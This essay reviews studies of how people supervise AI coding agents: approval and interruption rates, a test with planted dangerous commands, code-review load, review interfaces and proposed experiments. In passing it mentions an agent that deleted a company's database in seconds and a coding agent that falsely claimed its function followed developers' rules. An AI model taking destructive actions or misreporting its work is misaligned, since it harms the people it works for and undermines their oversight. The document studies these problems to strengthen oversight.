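Anthropic found that new Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By the time they had completed 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%.

The company interprets this as a change of method, in which newcomers approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions increase by four turns in every hundred, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls slight.

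An interruption also doesn't show that the user had spotted a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was adding missing technical context or correcting the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A turn without approval prompts may also run longer, leaving more time to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may already have differed at the start from those who gave up after ten.

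Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. If 3 commands in 100 deserved refusal, a 97% approval rate would be correct, provided that users refused those three.

An experiment in the same article tested whether people refuse the right prompts. A research company hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

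The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk when they approved the command. People may check more carefully when their own database could be damaged. But the stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes can't easily explain why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to argue for its own product. Auto mode replaces the prompts with software that checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans. Many users had already chosen to avoid some or all prompts. About half of those who run Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

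Users examined plans far more critically. When Claude presented a plan before starting work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were probably requests for small changes, but people evidently push back when an agent shows them something readable that is still easy to change.

The article gives a single rate for all permission prompts, so it doesn't show how often users reject code edits. It also has no figures on restored checkpoints. Its evidence is about action approval, and developers might read code more carefully than they read prompts.

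### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged by using AI. The researchers had the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and found that the company reached its target in the tenth month:

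| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

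An approval without a comment can mean that the reviewer read everything and found nothing to say, or that they never opened the diff. The company also chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval toward the end of the study, so part of the decline in human review resulted from that policy.

The drop in review affected all the company's code, not only the agents'. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labeled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

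The company saw no sudden fall in quality by the researchers' measures. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it. If the rename had put the wrong field name in the delivery company's data file, it would have counted as a success until somebody complained. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, production incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

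The company's records also don't cover what happened in the editor before a pull request existed. The author may have read every hunk of the agent's work before submitting it, or the colleague who approved it without comment may have been the only person to look at it.

Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. It reports that somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it.

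The same paper gives figures for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Across the full set of projects, other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these operators' pull requests. But the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the operators already worked with less review than most contributors.

Developers who took part in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that larger and more numerous pull requests cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. They found AI reviewers useful, but survey respondents who used them had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't.

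### When not reading makes sense

Some researchers and toolmakers think these figures reflect a sensible change in how people supervise agents. Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

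Watching seems to work best against slow mistakes. Respondents' most common reason for intervening, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user has time to notice an agent spending ten minutes building on the wrong table, but much less time to stop one like the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

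The other argument is that reading isn't worth the effort when little can go wrong. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they wouldn't use the AI's output directly in a high-priority task, but others described accepting low-stakes work with little checking. Another watched YouTube while Codex worked. One participant, who knew they were checking too little, called it a problem of discipline.

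The low detection rate in the experiment strengthens the argument for skipping some reviews, because the earlier example assumed that readers miss nothing. In that example, one turn in fifty hid a fault that took eight hours to sort out, and reading every change averaged 11 minutes a turn, against 12.5 for a quick check.

If readers catch only 39% of those hidden faults, the average time per turn with reading rises to about 16.8 minutes, because they still have to deal with most of the faults later. With these numbers, reading saves time only if it catches at least 84% of the faults that the quick check misses.

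The result reverses when the stakes are higher. If each hidden fault leads to 24 hours of work, the total time adds up to about 31.7 minutes a turn when developers rely on the quick check and about 28.5 when they read the changes, even at a 39% detection rate. So skipping review can be rational for a small internal tool and irrational for a payment system. The argument works only if developers can tell which kind of change they are looking at and adjust their attention to it.

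The survey offers limited evidence that developers read what they accept. Respondents gave agents a lot of freedom more often in testing (53%) than in planning (34%) or security work (39%), and they were least likely to let agents read passwords unchecked. But some developers trusted agents with nearly everything and others with very little, and differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents got. Differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Much of the remaining variation could still come from developers adjusting to the task in their own ways.

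Respondents who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also don't fit the argument well. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. They may work in test environments where a bad command does little damage, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

In the experiment, participants' average confidence was 4.50 on the task where three-quarters of them fixed the defect and 4.08 on the one where one in twelve did. Confidence would therefore be little help in choosing what to check.

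### Measurements that would separate choice from neglect

An experienced developer who skips unimportant reviews and one who has stopped paying attention produce the same record of quick approvals. To separate them, researchers would need to measure things on which the two would differ:

| Measurement | If developers choose where to look | If they have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's reading time on risky and trivial changes | Much longer for risky ones | Similar for both |
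| Planted faults, some serious and some minor, in the developer's own project | They catch most of the serious ones | They miss both kinds about equally |
| Refusals of dangerous commands as prompts accumulate | Stay level | Fall |
| Harmful actions while the developer is supervising | They stop most in time | They discover most afterward or never |

The third measurement has already pointed to neglect, since refusals in Anthropic's experiment fell from about 17% to about 5%. Repeating the experiment with developers on their own projects, where a wrong approval would appear to harm their work, would show how much of the neglect came from the artificial setting. The researchers could get general consent in advance and then, as in the original experiment, show a fake command that never runs.

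An editor can easily record how long a hunk stays on screen, but that time is harder to interpret because the developer may not be reading. More elaborate sensors may not solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues fitted their participants with eye-tracking glasses and heart-rate monitors, and neither reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from people who missed it. The share of time spent not typing was a better indicator, at 62% on silent-defect tasks where participants fixed the fault and 43% on those where they didn't. An editor could record these pauses, but someone would still have to match them to the faults that people found.

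Planting faults would be the most direct test, because researchers would know what there was to find. They would have to vary how serious the faults were, which the experiment with 36 people didn't do, and remove them all before the code reached customers. Developers who knew that some faults were planted might check more carefully than usual, so the test would have to run for months, until the novelty wore off.

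Anthropic counts how often users stop the agent, but a rise from 5% to 9% of turns is hard to interpret without knowing how often they should have stopped it. Researchers could have people identify the harmful or mistaken actions in a random sample of sessions, then calculate what share the user stopped in time. Wu and colleagues propose two related tests. The first would check whether developers who watch the agent closely read permission prompts less carefully, which could happen if they had moved their attention to something more useful. The second would check whether people pay less attention as the number of requests in a session grows.

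A company could trace each serious bug to the change that introduced it and check how much review that change received. If quickly approved changes caused few serious bugs, reviewers were probably choosing well which ones to skim. The company would need more detailed records than He and colleagues had. They couldn't see which files each pull request changed, so they could link later fixes to earlier work only roughly. The company would also need a record of what the author read in the editor before submitting the change.

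## Does the design of the review interface change how carefully people read?

Some Cursor users say the editor's new layout leads people to accept changes carelessly. If they're right, toolmakers could fix much of the problem by changing the controls. But developers may also read less carefully because agents produce more code than anyone can check, or because the agents' earlier work turned out fine. Better controls would help less with those causes.

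### Controls, volume or trust

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary one factor and hold the other two fixed. If the controls matter, people reviewing the same diff from the same agent should catch more faults with some controls than with others. If volume matters, they should catch fewer faults as the diff grows. If trust matters, people who have just watched the agent succeed several times should check less than people who have just watched it fail.

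Researchers have tested the effect of trust on careful reading more directly than the effect of interface controls. Everyone in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues used the same interface, so differences in controls can't explain why participants seemed more careful right after a visible failure. Interviews before the experiment also suggest that trust matters. One person checked the AI's work at first but later stopped, explaining, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

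The effect of volume is harder to separate from the effect of trust. At the company that doubled its output, human comments became rarer as each reviewer's load grew, but the reviewers also gained months of experience with AI-written code and may have come to trust it more. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, too, testers may have refused less often late in a session because they were tired of prompts or because they had grown used to harmless ones.

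An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), avoids this because each decision concerned a single revision. The 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity isn't the same as volume, but the result suggests that people review code less carefully when it is harder to read, even if the buttons stay the same.

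### Controls that ease acceptance and controls that prompt reading

Bulk acceptance means accepting many changes at once without examining them individually. VS Code has several controls that allow it, and others that bring the developer closer to the code:

| Control in VS Code | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Keep all pending edits | Click once |
| Timed acceptance, in Local sessions | Nothing, once the setting is on |
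| Staging that counts as keeping | Stage the files in Source Control |
| Jump to the next pending change | Decide on the change now on screen |
| "Mark as Reviewed" | Click in the toolbar of a file's diff, and again if the file changes |
| Comment on a selected range | Choose particular lines and write about them |

The first three clear the pending marks from all 14 hunks of the rename even if the developer never opens a file. Timed acceptance goes furthest because it treats doing nothing as approval. According to VS Code's documentation, a developer who wants more time has to hover over the controls in the editor to stop the countdown. Staging clears the marks even if the developer staged the files only as a precaution before the next prompt. Cursor 3 hides the marks unless the developer turns them back on.

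The other three controls at least show the developer the code. A comment is the best evidence of reading because writing a sensible one requires looking at the lines. But a developer may leave no comment on a hunk either because it is correct or because they skipped it.

The layout of the diff might matter too. VS Code's Agents window normally opens all of a session's changes in one long diff, but developers can set it to show one file at a time. The documentation doesn't cover whether this setting, or any control in the table, affects how many faults people catch.

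### A live map of the project

An interface can make reading easier by showing where a change fits in the project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that adds a graph of the project beside the chat with the agent. The graph shows up to about eight parts of the program as cards, with arrows for how they work together. Cards blink while the agent reads or edits the matching files, and those whose files it changed stay highlighted until the next request.

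Sixteen developers completed three coding tasks that built on one another, eight with the graph and eight with only the chat. They then took a test on the project. They could still look at the project during the test but couldn't instruct the agent. On questions about the features the agent had just built for them, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without. With so few people, the result is compatible with a sizable advantage for either group.

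Each group earned 44 of a possible 128 points on those questions, about a third, even with the project open in front of them. The graph users earned 37 of their points for explaining how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 for the others, who did better at naming exact locations in the code. Understanding how parts relate could help in the rename, where a developer has to realize that `export.py` depends on a name in `columns.py`.

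The graph also didn't stop people from accepting changes unread. It reported changes to particular parts of the program 19 times, and participants looked at one of those parts before their next request in only 9 cases, although a few more may be missing because of gaps in the logs. All eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Participants had little reason to read the changes, since the tasks came with ready-made tests and every attempt passed. Participants in both groups described pasting the instructions straight into the agent.

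Chou and colleagues suggest that a graph could show reviewers where a change belongs before they read the diff, but they did not test code review, and nobody in the study had to find a planted fault. Graph users trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 out of 20 compared with 18. Lower trust might make people more careful, but this result doesn't show that it did.

### Telling reviewers who wrote the code

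A simpler change is to label code that a model wrote. Reviewers say it matters to them who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they need more evidence to approve a pull request written by an AI than one written by a person. If they were still unsure about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had.

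Researchers can use eye-tracking to check such claims against behavior. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference had to come from the label.

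Participants looked at labeled code for longer. On a 25-line passage, they spent about 15 extra seconds, a 60% increase, but there was no meaningful difference on very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between pauses, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change how far they jumped. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show that they spent more time on it without changing how they read.

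It isn't clear that the extra seconds helped. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to measure whether anybody found them, and told participants so. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so participants may have spent part of the time comparing the prompt with the code.

Earlier experiments with labels saying who wrote the code give mixed results. In a study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did some of the work better. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers were about as likely to accept a revision labeled as a person's as one labeled as an AI's. Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That would be a poor habit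 in the rename, because the agent rewrote the tests too.

Labels on a patch can also affect how much attention reviewers give it. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked 37 students as they reviewed six Java patches labeled with a senior or junior author and a high or low priority. Students put more visual effort into high-priority patches and rated their quality higher, even though the researchers had controlled the patches' quality. Neither label changed whether students accepted a patch. The students said the labels hadn't influenced them, so asking developers whether an interface affects their reading may not be reliable.

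In an editor, marking the two or three hunks that most need attention would be more useful than an "AI-generated" label, which would add little because the agent wrote nearly all the pending edits. Chou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vasconcelos and colleagues tried something similar with code completion. Highlighting the words that a programmer would probably need to change led to faster and better-aimed edits. Highlighting the words that the model had been least likely to generate didn't help, so an editor can't simply display the model's own uncertainty.

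### Showing how the agent got there

Fourteen of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking study used the prompt in the label to understand the code or check it against the request. An agent's full work record also includes the agent's messages and every command with its output. In the rename, the record would show that a single command rewrote all nine test files, which the diff can't show.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether such records help reviewers find problems. The reviewers were AI agents, not people. Other agents had first produced 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks, and a language model compared these with correct solutions to write a list of 882 problems. The researchers then measured each reviewer's recall, meaning the share of the listed problems that it found:

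| What the review agent had besides the code | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full work record | 25.9% |
| The record, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The record, from which it first chose useful evidence | 27.8% |
| Only the messages from the user and the agent | 29.0% |
| The record, turned into a list of questions tied to evidence | 30.4% |

The four selective methods raised recall by about 4 to 7 percentage points, while the full record raised it by less than 3 and made the results worse for one of the three models that wrote the code. Only about 10% of the full record's text reached the reviewers. The best method helped most with 51 problems that explained why a solution had failed its task, raising recall for them from 22.9% to 40.4%.

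In one case, the coding agent wrote that its new function would still follow the rules developers had set for converting data. The review agent tested that claim and found it false. A person could use the record the same way, by looking for claims the coding agent never checked.

Some of the gain may have come simply from the user's original request, which the record included, whereas agents with only the code received no description of the task. A developer reviewing their own session already knows what they asked for and might gain less. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, which take up a person's time.

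Nobody has yet reported the same test with people. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes one in which developers would review agents' changes with the diff alone, with the prompt, with a short explanation of the reasons, or with the full record. The test would measure the defects they find, their false alarms, whether they accept the right changes, and how long they take.

### Making people think before they accept

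All these designs offer developers more information but leave them free to ignore it. A cognitive forcing function makes them think before they can continue, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea with 199 people, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents. The extra steps changed how people behaved, but they made the system less pleasant to use and didn't affect everyone equally.

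Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tried a strict version in Cursor. The 78 participants were students and recent bootcamp graduates who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the library they had to use. Some worked without AI, some used it freely, and some had to pass an "Explanation Gate", which worked as follows:

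1. A plugin noticed when the AI inserted at least two lines or 50 characters at once.
2. It blocked the editor and asked the participant to explain how the code worked.
3. A second model scored the explanation from 1 to 5.
4. A score of 3 or more let the code through. A lower score brought two or three guiding questions and another try.

The plugin also blocked ways around the gate, such as Cursor's own button for keeping a file. Participants with the gate built about as much working software as those who used AI freely. Everyone then had 30 minutes to maintain the program without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had the gate.

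So having to explain the code can leave novices with a better understanding of it. The experiment didn't measure whether they rejected more faulty code when they first saw it, and experienced developers may benefit less. The gate would also miss some faults because it doesn't check small insertions. An agent that replaced only the line `phone=row["contact_phone"],` would insert fewer than 50 characters, so the plugin would accept the change without asking a question, even if the database still had a `phone` column.

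The gate might also lose its effect with use. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and that seeing a permission request doesn't mean they understand it. The gate was tested in a session that lasted only two hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past such a step. It recommends adding friction in selected places, such as changes to high-impact files or very large diffs, rather than everywhere. In the rename, that could mean asking the developer, before the migration runs, to state what it will break, and asking nothing about the three hunks that change comments.

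### The missing comparison

No published controlled experiment appears to compare reviewing hunk by hunk with reviewing a whole session. Rahman and colleagues report that, in related design work, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues developed with 17 practitioners a layered method for reviewing large AI-written changes, then surveyed 43 people about it. The survey collected opinions of the method, which don't show how many faults reviewers catch with it.

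An experiment to settle the question would use recorded agent sessions, so that everyone reviewed identical code. The researchers would match the sessions for length and difficulty, plant one silent defect in most of them, and leave the rest correct to measure how often people reject good work. The defects should be of several kinds, because each interface may suit a different one. A reviewer can spot a `<=` that should be `<` by reading one hunk, but has to read two files to notice that a constant in one no longer matches its use in the other.

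The comparison would also have to separate the size of each decision from its timing, because hunk-by-hunk review usually happens while the agent works and session-level review happens afterward. Researchers could add a third version in which developers see the finished work but still keep or undo each hunk. All three versions would offer the same tests, search tools and freedom to run the program. Each developer would use all three in random order, on different sessions.

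The main measures would be the share of defects found and the total time, including time spent repairing code after undoing part of a change. Researchers should also run the final code, since undoing one hunk of a working rename may break it. To relate the results to the three explanations, they could repeat some sessions with ten times as many hunks, and run others right after several correct sessions or a visible failure.

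The experiment would need to be larger than most so far. Suppose developers find 39% of defects with one interface, the rate in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and 54% with another. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 170 defect reviews per interface, assuming the reviews are independent. The Dissanayake study had 71 usable results in total. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require about 380 reviews per interface.

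Toolmakers could run a rougher version on real work. Copilot users in VS Code and people who work in Cursor's Editor Window can already choose whether to see pending edits. Comparing people who chose different settings would be misleading, because careful developers may prefer the setting with more buttons. A company would have to assign the settings at random to developers who agreed to take part, and trace later bugs to the sessions that introduced them.
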